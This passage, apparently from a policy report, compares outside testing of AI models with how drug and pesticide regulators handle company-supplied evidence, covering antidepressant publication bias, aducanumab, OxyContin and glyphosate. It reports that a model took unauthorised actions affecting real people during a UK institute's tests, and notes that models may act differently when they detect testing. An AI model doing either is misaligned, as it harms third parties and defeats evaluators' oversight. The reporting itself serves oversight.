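A public institute meets one part of the definition of independent assessment because it can choose its own questions, but it usually has no control over whether it gets access to the model. The House of Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when a public body and a company disagree about safety. American developers may now also need their own government's agreement, as the September dispute showed.

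Testers also need the right version of a model, because testing with the safeguards on can understate what it can do. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. ENISA also got access through Glasswing, whose members Anthropic selects, so its tests are not fully independent even if it chose every question itself.

Outside testers can lose access for safety reasons, even when a company isn't trying to avoid scrutiny. During the UK institute's tests of Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, as was standard practice there at the time. Anthropic later paused some external hacking evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A pause after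 such an incident is reasonable, but officials have fewer outside results while it lasts.

The same incident offers some reassurance about the institute's freedom to publish. The institute reported the model's behaviour, and its own part in the incident, on 4 August. It released a further investigation on 23 October, the same day Anthropic released its account, so readers could compare the two. But a tester that depends on voluntary access still has a reason to be tactful, because a company that dislikes one report can withhold the next model. Outsiders would struggle to detect this restraint, since it would appear only as milder wording or an unpublished finding.

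Some people would give the AI Security Institute (AISI) legal rights of access. The Tony Blair Institute supports legislation on the safety of the most advanced models but opposes making AISI a regulator, because it thinks this would damage AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. Companies may also share more with a tester that cannot punish them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside companies also depend on what employees will tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

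OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

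Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company can have good reasons to control how its staff share confidential material, even with an evaluator it has invited. OpenAI had also cooperated with METR that year, including on the Hugging Face attack, so it was not refusing all outside scrutiny. But METR relies heavily on interviews and questionnaires, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell it less, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

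## Medicines: how regulators handle companies' own trial data

Drug companies, like AI developers, run most of the tests that governments use to judge their products. They design and pay for the trials, analyse the results and submit the studies and summaries that support an application for approval. Regulators rarely run their own trials. They deal with the conflict of interest by controlling how companies produce and report the evidence.

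### How the FDA approves a drug

A company must prove its case to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new medicine. Since 1962 the law has required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that the drug works, as well as evidence that it is safe. The process usually goes like this:

1. Before testing the drug on people, the company sends the FDA a protocol, which is a detailed plan of the trial. The FDA can stop a trial it considers unsafe, and the two sides often discuss the design of the final large trials, known as phase 3.
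2. The protocol names the primary outcome, the measure on which the trial will succeed or fail, and specifies how the company will analyse it.
3. The company registers with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application, and the FDA makes a table of them all.
4. The company reports the results by the methods in the protocol. It also submits the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians use to check the company's analysis.
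5. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that took part and compare the submitted data with patients' records.
6. The FDA may consult a committee of outside experts. It usually follows their advice but does not have to.
7. The FDA approves the drug and the wording of its label, or refuses and tells the company what is missing.

No drug is completely safe, so the FDA approves one when it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks for the use described on the label.

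Fixing the primary outcome in advance matters because a company that measures enough things will probably find a good result by luck. Suppose a drug does nothing, and each outcome has a 5% chance of looking like a success anyway. If a trial measures 20 independent outcomes, this is the chance that at least one of them looks successful:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A company that could choose its main outcome after seeing the results would therefore have something to advertise about two-thirds of the time, compared with 5% if it had to choose beforehand.

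The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses most new medicines for the European Union, relies more on the company's own analysis. It receives detailed trial reports and can ask for data on individual patients, but it has not routinely re-run the analysis itself. In 2022 it began a pilot project to find out whether it should. Experts from two national agencies normally lead the assessment, and the European Commission makes the formal decision after the EMA gives its opinion.

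### Published trials compared with the FDA's files

Researchers have used the FDA's files to measure how much better a drug can look in medical journals than in the full record. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and compared the published main result with the FDA's verdict.

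| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 48 of 51 trials (94%) reported as successful, while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA emphasized a favorable result other than the disappointing primary outcome, which nine of them omitted.

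The drugs also seemed more effective in the journals than they were. Turner and colleagues measured effect size in a standard way, as the difference between drug and placebo divided by the spread in patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Each drug still beat a placebo when the researchers combined all its trials, so the FDA had not approved ineffective drugs. The researchers could not determine whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them.

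An update, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), covered 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published in journals as positive. Of the 15 unsuccessful trials, seven were reported accurately, six were not published, and two appeared only in a combined article that highlighted a favourable analysis. The share of unsuccessful trials reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of effect size had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the exaggeration almost disappeared.

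New rules on public registration probably explain part of the improvement. The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered before they began, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have made companies more careful. Enforcement of the registration rules has been weak. More than $5 billion in potential fines had gone uncollected by the time of the update, and many journals still publish trials that were registered late or not at all.

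Turner and colleagues could measure this bias only because the FDA had its own complete record of the trials. Someone who read only the journals would not have known that the other 23 trials existed. An official who reads a system card is in much the same position, because no public body has a list of all the tests the developer ran. If a developer ran 20 tests for dangerous abilities and reported only the 12 most reassuring, the card could mislead even if everything in it were accurate, and nobody could measure the bias as Turner and colleagues did.

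Even the FDA has not always made its full record public. For *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008), Irving Kirsch and colleagues asked the FDA for everything it could release on six antidepressants. The material lacked a basic figure, the average change in patients' scores, for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat a placebo.

### Does company funding change the results?

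Cochrane is an international network that reviews medical evidence. Its *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined the findings of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others (risk ratio) | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
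| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if half of independent studies found a product effective, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The evidence on harms is too thin to support any conclusion. The last row suggests that readers should trust a sponsored study's results more than its summary of them, and the same caution applies to an AI company's executive summary.

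The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as others on most of them and better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who is getting the real drug. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship itself leads to more favourable results. The comparison cannot quite prove that, since companies may fund drugs that already look promising. But a company can also influence the result of a well-run trial through its choice of question, for instance by comparing its drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment. A regulator cannot correct for that choice by re-running the statistics, because the data still come from the same comparison.

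### A briefing document written with the company

When the FDA reviewed aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, it had all the data and still allowed its account of the evidence to merge with the company's. Biogen ran two phase 3 trials of identical design, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis found that they were unlikely to succeed. When data that had come in since the interim analysis were included, patients on the high dose in Study 302 had declined slightly less than those on placebo, by 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, while those on the high dose in Study 301 had done slightly worse than those on placebo.

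In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the results together. Staff of two US House of Representatives committees later spent 18 months investigating what followed. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the two sides in the year after the agreement (*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, 2022).

The FDA normally gives its outside advisers one briefing document from the company and another from its own reviewers. For aducanumab, the FDA and Biogen wrote a joint one. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses, and the FDA advised on Biogen's sections. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and put it in Biogen's part of the document, where it remained in the final version. The FDA's statisticians, who had doubts about the drug,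 received the draft only two or three days before their comments were due.

The advisory committee met on 6 November 2020. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, reported four votes:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support that? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
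| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all three trials, can Study 302 serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members also objected to how the FDA had framed the questions. In the first question, the FDA asked them to consider Study 302 "independently and without regard for Study 301". Even the committee's non-voting industry representative disliked separating two identical trials. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician, called the presentation "terrifically one-sided". However, the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) openly described Study 301 as a negative study.

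FDA staff also disagreed among themselves, according to the minutes of an internal council that met in March and April 2021, which the committees released in *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022). The neurology reviewers thought Study 301 had probably failed because fewer of its patients received the full high dose. The statisticians replied that patients on the high dose in Study 301 had done no better than those on the low dose, even after a protocol change allowed more of them to receive the full dose. They also complained that Biogen and some FDA reviewers had given extra weight to secondary outcomes after seeing the results, which a protocol is supposed to prevent.

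After the council's unfavourable feedback, the FDA changed the basis for approval. On 7 June 2021 it granted accelerated approval, which allows a company to rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was a reduction in amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The statisticians had found little or no link in Study 302 between how much amyloid a patient lost and how that patient fared, although the FDA's clinical pharmacologists thought such patient-level comparisons could mislead. The FDA never asked the advisory committee about accelerated approval, and three committee members resigned in protest.

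An internal FDA review had already concluded that the joint document was "not an appropriate approach in this instance", given the disagreement among the agency's staff. It also found that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the application were appropriate, because patients badly needed a treatment. Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) notes that House Democrats released the congressional findings, and that the FDA carried out the recommendations while maintaining that its officials had acted properly.

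The joint document did not persuade the outside experts who read it, but it showed how far the reviewers closest to the company had come to share its hopes. Biogen also got the broad label it had applied for, despite doubts among its own Alzheimer's team leaders. The FDA recommended wording that covered everyone with the disease, although the trials had included only people in the early stages, and narrowed the label a month after approval. In Europe, the EMA's experts recommended refusal in December 2021, and Biogen withdrew its application the following April. The FDA had examined the raw data most closely and still approved the drug, so access to data does not guarantee a sound decision.

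### The abuse claim on OxyContin's label

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma, on 12 December 1995. According to the original label, delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (attached to Stanley, 2019, a Utah legal filing by a lawyer for Richard Sackler, whose family owned Purdue). Purdue had not studied whether people were less likely to abuse OxyContin, and the FDA had not required it to.

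The reasoning behind the sentence was that drug users prefer a quick high, which a tablet that releases its contents over 12 hours does not provide. But this is true only if people swallow the tablet whole, and the same label carried a warning in capital letters that a broken, chewed or crushed tablet could release a dangerous dose all at once.

It is not clear who wrote the sentence. A draft label from December 1994 did not contain it, but a version from August 1995 did. In Marketplace's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Response* (2017), Purdue says the FDA added it and quotes sworn testimony from Robert Reder, the employee who had handled the label. When a lawyer asked whether the FDA had added it on its own, Reder answered, "As best I can recall, yes."

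The FDA's own account makes Purdue's version plausible, even though Purdue has an obvious interest in blaming the regulator. Jenkins (2002), in *Statement by John K. Jenkins, M.D.*, told the Senate that the FDA had expected the slow-release design to make abuse less likely. The agency based this partly on the sales history of MS Contin, an earlier slow-release painkiller from Purdue that had led to few reports of abuse. Even if an official wrote the sentence, some of the evidence behind it came from Purdue's own experience. The FDA's medical reviewer for OxyContin, Curtis Wright, later became a Purdue executive, according to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. His move is a reason for suspicion, but it does not establish that he wrote the sentence or favoured Purdue.

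Reports of widespread abuse reached the FDA in 2000. In July 2001 the agency and Purdue removed the sentence, which had been on the label for more than five years, and added a boxed warning, the strongest kind, about crushing the tablets and then injecting or snorting them. In 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin by promoting it as less addictive and less open to abuse than other painkillers. In 2013 the FDA decided that the original version's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, since a newer version was harder to abuse and relieved pain just as well.

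### The case that the system works

Supporters of company testing can point out that the FDA had judged about half the antidepressant trials unsuccessful from the start, even though the published results misled journal readers. John Ioannidis, a well-known critic of weak medical studies, argued in *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (2008) that regulatory review leaves less room for manipulating analyses and distorting results. Company testing also means that the public does not have to pay for most of the trials, and that the company that knows the drug best does the work.

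The aducanumab case can also be used to defend the system, because several other bodies limited the damage. Major hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided to pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen had predicted sales of up to $18 billion a year, but earned $3 million from the drug in 2021 and gave it up in 2024. Congress tightened the rules on accelerated approval in December 2022, as BioPharma Dive reported in its summary of the House investigation. The FDA's belief that removing amyloid could help patients also gained support in September 2022, when Biogen and its partner Eisai announced that another such drug had slowed patients' decline in a large trial.

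This defence is strongest on companies hiding or reshaping their results, the problem the approval process was designed to solve. Aducanumab and OxyContin went wrong in other ways. FDA reviewers became too confident in aducanumab after spending a year analysing it with its maker, and nobody required a study of what would happen when people crushed an OxyContin tablet. Turner and colleagues also looked only at FDA-approved drugs and only at whether they worked, so their studies offer little reassurance about safety.

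### Which safeguards exist for AI

| Safeguard for medicines | Closest counterpart for AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator sees the protocol before the trial | Thresholds in a developer's safety framework | Developers choose most of the tests and can change them |
| A register of trials | None | Outsiders cannot count unreported tests |
| Raw data for the regulator | Internal data that developers show evaluators such as METR | The developer usually decides what to share |
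| Re-analysis by the regulator | Tests by bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute | Access is often voluntary |
| Inspection | The EU AI Office's power to demand documents and evaluate models | It has applied only since August 2026 |
| The company must prove its case | The developer's own judgement that the risk is acceptable | Governments have set no general standard of proof |
| Power to refuse approval | EU powers to restrict a model; the US export order of June 2026 | Neither is a routine decision before release |
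| A label approved by the regulator | The system card | The developer decides the wording |
| Reports of side effects | Incident reports under laws such as California's SB 53 | Many incidents fall outside the definitions |

The safeguards that produced Turner's findings have the weakest counterparts in AI. A safety framework, like a trial protocol, commits the company to some tests in advance, but a company that dislikes a result can revise the framework before the next model. The model reports under the EU's Code of Practice come closest to a dossier, but developers do not have to register every test before running it.

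If officials can get access to an AI model, they can check some of the developer's claims themselves instead of re-analysing the company's data. Drug regulators lack this advantage, because the FDA would need years and hundreds of patients to repeat a phase 3 trial. By contrast, the UK institute published its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Where the comparison fails

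A drug's chemistry stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so evidence about it remains useful for decades. AI models change much faster. Biogen enrolled the first patient in its drug's phase 3 trials in September 2015, and the FDA approved the drug almost six years later. Anthropic announced the successor to Claude Fable 5.1 ten weeks after the date on that model's system card. Developers can also change a model's safeguards or the software around it after release. By the time a review on the FDA's timescale ended, few people would usually still be using the model.

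Medicine also has better-established endpoints. Psychiatrists broadly agree on which depression scales to use, though they argue about them, and a trial can follow what happens to real patients. Nobody can run a trial to count how many biological attacks a model causes, so developers test whether it can answer virology questions or help an expert plan, then infer the danger. Nearly all the evidence on catastrophic risk consists of what the FDA calls surrogate endpoints. Experts with the same data can disagree about a surrogate even when they can compare it with patients' actual health, as they did over aducanumab.

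Most drug trials measure what happens when patients take a medicine as directed, but many of the worst dangers from AI involve people who deliberately misuse a model. OxyContin is a closer parallel, because testing a model only with its safeguards on is like testing only whole tablets and not crushed ones. Bowen and colleagues found that companies have rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Some AI risks have no parallel in medicine. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, and a developer may use an unreleased model to speed up the development of the next one.

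These differences make it hard to copy the whole approval process, particularly its long trials and its single decision before sale, but they matter much less for keeping a register of tests. A developer could tell a regulator which tests for dangerous abilities it was about to run, and later submit every result, even if the model changed every ten weeks and experts still disagreed about what the tests measured.

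## Chemicals and pesticides: how regulators use company dossiers

Pesticide companies, like drug companies, pay for most of the tests that regulators use to judge their products. They also summarise the results and, in the European Union, review what independent scientists have published about the substance. Parts of some dossiers and many of the official assessments based on them are public, so researchers have been able to measure how much of the companies' wording governments adopted.

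### From dossier to decision

Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, describe how the EU approves the active substance in a pesticide:

1. The company submits a dossier of study reports, summaries and its own assessment. By law it must report every study it has performed, even one that the rules did not require.
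2. One member state, the rapporteur, evaluates the dossier and writes an assessment report, with help from a second country.
3. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) invites comments from the public, the company and other member states, and brings national experts together to discuss disputed points.
4. EFSA publishes its conclusions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) separately considers whether to classify the substance as a hazard, for example as a cause of cancer.
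5. The European Commission approves or rejects the substance, with the support of a qualified majority of member states. National authorities then decide which products containing it companies may sell.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does the whole assessment itself. It specifies which test results a company must supply, reviews them, and weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits. It reassesses each pesticide every 15 years.

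Regulators check industrial chemicals less closely than pesticides. Under the EU's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must submit a registration dossier to the European Chemicals Agency, which examines only a share of the dossiers in detail. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies go on selling tens of thousands of existing chemicals without new tests. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on the risk of each new chemical before it goes on sale.

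### Good laboratory practice

In 1976 Adrian Gross, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration, noticed problems in a rat study by Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), one of the largest toxicology laboratories in the United States. Investigators found that IBT had invented data and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. When animals rotted before anyone examined them, IBT staff wrote "TBD" in their notes, short for "too badly decomposed". The EPA audited IBT's pesticide studies and judged most of them invalid. Companies had to replace studies they had submitted, including Monsanto, the maker of glyphosate. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT managers of fraud.

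Regulators had approved products on the strength of these studies because they saw only the finished reports. The Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules called good laboratory practice, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted an international version in 1981. A laboratory that follows the rules must do several things:

- A named study director approves a written plan before the work starts.
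- Staff sign and date the raw data as they record them, and the laboratory keeps them in an archive.
- A quality assurance unit that takes no part in the study inspects the work and checks the report against the data.
- The laboratory keeps a master schedule of all its studies.
- Government inspectors visit and audit the laboratory.

These rules make it harder to invent results, but they don't ensure that a company asked the right question or interpreted the answer fairly. They have also given company studies an advantage over academic ones. Many regulators rate studies on a scale that Hans-Joachim Klimisch, a scientist at the chemical company BASF, published with colleagues in 1997. A study generally needs to follow good laboratory practice to earn the top rating, "reliable without restriction", and academic studies seldom follow it. According to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail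 the health effects of pesticides*, a 2021 commentary, regulators typically ignore or give little weight to otherwise sound studies that don't follow the rules.

### How much of the glyphosate assessment Germany copied

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup, is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. When a group of companies called the Glyphosate Task Force applied to renew glyphosate's EU approval, Germany was the rapporteur, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health risks. In 2015, after a Guardian article suggested that the companies had written much of the assessment, the German agriculture ministry said that the chapters on published research contained only assessments by BfR staff.

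Nine members of the European Parliament later commissioned a plagiarism check of the official assessment. In *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) used software to find text that the assessment shared with the companies' application, then read the matching passages to decide whether the authority had passed off the companies' work as its own.

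| Part of the assessment | Responsible authority | Copied, but not classed as plagiarism | Classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies on health | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Published studies on health | BfR | 22.7% | 50.1% |
| Published studies on the environment | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The BfR disclosed the copying in the first row, explaining that it was reproducing the companies' summaries of their own studies and putting its comments in italics. In the chapters on published research, readers could not tell the companies' text from the BfR's. The BfR had copied all 58 of the companies' reliability ratings, including those that dismissed studies linking glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. Even its description of how it had reviewed the research came mostly from the companies' application.

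The BfR rejected the accusation of plagiarism when critics first made it in 2017. It said regulators commonly included passages from a company's documents after reviewing them critically, and that authorities had used the same procedure for more than 450 other pesticide substances. Its president later argued that an assessment report is an administrative document, so the standards for scientific publications do not apply. EFSA said a rapporteur that agrees with a company's summary may use the text directly.

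This defence has some force, because an official who has checked a correct summary gains little by rewording it. But it is hard to believe that the BfR independently reached the same rating 58 times. If a reviewer had a 95% chance of agreeing with each rating, and the ratings were independent, the chance of agreeing with all of them would be:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5%

The Environment Agency's section also shows that German officials could assess published research without copying much. One of the two analysts, Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, worked for an environmental group and had already written in a book that the BfR copied. This is a reason to be cautious about what the analysts classed as plagiarism, but there is less reason to doubt the amount of matching text, which anyone can check.

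Copying also affected the substance of the assessment. The BfR at first relied on the companies' statistics for five cancer studies in mice. When it reanalysed the data, it found eight statistically significant increases in tumours, seven of which it had missed. It made this correction after the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in March 2015. The BfR still concluded that the evidence as a whole did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

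### Why IARC and EFSA disagreed

EFSA agreed with the BfR in November 2015. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), who all worked at EFSA or the BfR, give the EU's side of the dispute in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*.

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Can it cause cancer, and how risky are the intended uses? |
| Substance | Pure glyphosate and commercial products | Mainly pure glyphosate |
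| Company studies | Only what regulators had published about them | Full reports |
| Animal cancer studies | Two in mice and five in rats | Five further valid studies, two in mice and three in rats |
| Evidence from people | "Limited", but a causal link is credible | Very limited, and insufficient for classification |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely |

Tarazona and colleagues think the extra animal studies help explain the disagreement. The two bodies had given equivalent classifications to 29 of the 53 pesticides they had both assessed. Where they differed, the EU was stricter slightly more often.

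Participants in a workshop on how agencies evaluate evidence had a different explanation. According to their report, *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* (2022), the verdicts differed mainly because the agencies judged animal evidence differently. There are two common ways to test whether a chemical caused tumours. A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated animals, and a trend test looks for a rise across all the doses. Suppose researchers give four groups of 50 mice evenly spaced doses, starting at zero, and find 0, 1, 2 and 4 tumours. If the chemical had no effect, these would be the chances of a result at least this strong:

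- All four tumours in the top-dose group, when comparing it only with the untreated group: about 6%
- A rise this steep across all four groups: about 2%

By the usual 5% standard, the trend is significant but the pairwise difference is not. EFSA and the EPA both discounted positive trends in the glyphosate studies partly because the pairwise differences were not significant. Under the EPA's own guidelines, however, significance in either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Regulators can still doubt a trend for other reasons, such as unusually few tumours in the untreated animals.

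The evidence on DNA damage depended heavily on who ran the tests. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compared the studies that IARC and the EPA used.

| Tests for DNA damage or mutation | Company tests that were positive | Published tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 1 of 52 (2%) | 35 of 52 (67%) |
| Commercial products | 0 of 43 (0%) | 49 of 65 (75%) |

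Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing over glyphosate. The gap between company and published results is too large to ignore, but the companies' influence over their results may not explain all of it. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, while nearly all the tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from published research. Journals may also prefer positive results. Benbrook adds that the EPA concentrated on what the public might eat or drink, while IARC also considered farm workers and others who are exposed to much more.

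Secrecy made the dispute harder to settle. IARC, an independent body, uses only publicly available evidence, so it reached its verdict without company studies that regulators had kept confidential, including some of the evidence they considered most important. EFSA reviewed glyphosate again in 2023 and found no critical areas of concern, although its *Glyphosate* lists data gaps and a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of 23 proposed uses. The Commission renewed the approval for ten years that November.

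### The ghost-written review

In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of the evidence on Monsanto's herbicide Roundup by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, none of whom worked for the company. They concluded that, under present and expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

Internal emails that became public in a 2017 lawsuit suggest that Monsanto staff wrote much of the 2000 review. In 2015 William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, proposed saving money on another paper by having the company write it while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the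 review's acknowledgements properly credited the company's scientists. Williams's college investigated in 2017 and found "no evidence" that he had broken its policy on ghost-writing.

Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral researcher in New Zealand, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied how the review spread. They compared its citations with those of other academic work on glyphosate, looked for it in government documents, and examined the editing history of Wikipedia articles that used it. They summarise their findings in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025):

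- The review was among the most cited 0.1% of academic works on glyphosate. Retraction Watch gives a total of 614 citations in the Web of Science database.
- The vast majority of papers that cited it did not mention its questionable origins.
- Government health bodies, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, went on citing it without a warning after 2017.
- Several Wikipedia editors tried to add a note about the ghost-writing, but more senior editors kept it out.

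In one of the official documents, published in 2011, the Canadian Forest Service used the review to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and called reviews of this kind "the most credible and reliable sources of information". Health New Zealand cited the review in a 2024 guideline for public health officers, according to the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

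Citations show how far the review spread, but not whether it changed a decision. Health New Zealand cited it to support a statement that glyphosate has low acute toxicity, which is a separate question from whether it causes cancer. A 2016 report for New Zealand's Environmental Protection Authority cited the review and found, as the review had, that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The toxicologist Ian Shaw takes this as evidence of influence, but the report might have reached the same conclusion without the review.

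When asked in 2017 whether the ghost-writing had affected its own work, EFSA replied that it would make no difference even if the allegations were true (EFSA, 2017). The 2000 review was one of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and EU experts had the original studies and the raw data. They also knew of Monsanto's involvement, because the review acknowledged that the company had supplied unpublished studies. EFSA added that it had disagreed with the applicants by insisting on a limit for short-term exposure to glyphosate in food.

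EFSA's answer about the review itself is persuasive, but companies could still shape the assessment through the dossier. The emails also featured a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, whom the Glyphosate Task Force had paid. Kier also wrote the section on published studies of DNA damage in the companies' application. The BfR copied nearly all of that section and left out his name.

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the 2000 review in July 2025, and it did so that November. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes the retraction notice, in which Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two chief editors, doubted the "independence and accountability" of the review's authors. He also objected that the review based its conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies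 existed. He said nobody had complained to him before, though the emails had been public for eight years.

Sixty-six scientists have asked the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. They say the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to all the data reached similar conclusions. They also criticise Kaurov and Oreskes for accepting money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation campaigns against industry. Some of the 66 work for chemical companies or consultancies.

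Borgert and colleagues are right that hidden authorship does not make a conclusion false. They also say that modern regulators such as EFSA and the EPA do not rely on secondary reviews, which matches EFSA's account. But the Canadian Forest Service and Health New Zealand cited this review. It probably mattered more to officials who had no data of their own and needed a short, authoritative answer than to agencies that had the original studies.

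### Studies that European officials did not receive

Even a regulator that reads an entire dossier can miss a study the company left out. Mie and Rudén looked for such omissions by comparing the developmental neurotoxicity studies that companies had given authorities on both sides of the Atlantic. In these studies, researchers give a chemical to pregnant and nursing rats and examine the brains and behaviour of the offspring.

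They identified 35 studies that companies had submitted to the EPA on pesticides for which EU dossiers were available. Nine of these (26%) were missing from the most recent EU dossier, and in none of the nine cases did Mie and Rudén find a justification. Three of the missing studies later affected EU decisions:

| Pesticide | Date of study | How it came to light in the EU | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
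| Abamectin | 2005, repeated in 2007 | Austria, the rapporteur, requested it between 2016 and 2018 | EFSA lowered the safe limits, and some uses faced restrictions |
| Ethoprophos | 2004 | EFSA noticed in 2017 that the renewal dossier lacked it | It contributed to the refusal to renew approval in 2019 |
| Pymetrozine | 2003 | German officials learned of it around 2017 | It contributed to a classification for reproductive harm |

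Another four could have affected a decision. Of the remaining two, one made no difference, and Mie and Rudén had too little information to judge the other.

These gaps do not prove that companies deliberately hid the results. Companies often sell the rights to a pesticide, and several may apply together for its renewal, so Mie and Rudén could not tell whether the company that paid for a study had failed to pass it on or the applicant had failed to submit it. EU officials had evaluated the ethoprophos study in 2005, but a different company left it out of the 2016 dossier. The 26% figure covers only one type of study, and only studies that the EPA had received, so it cannot include any that a company withheld from both authorities.

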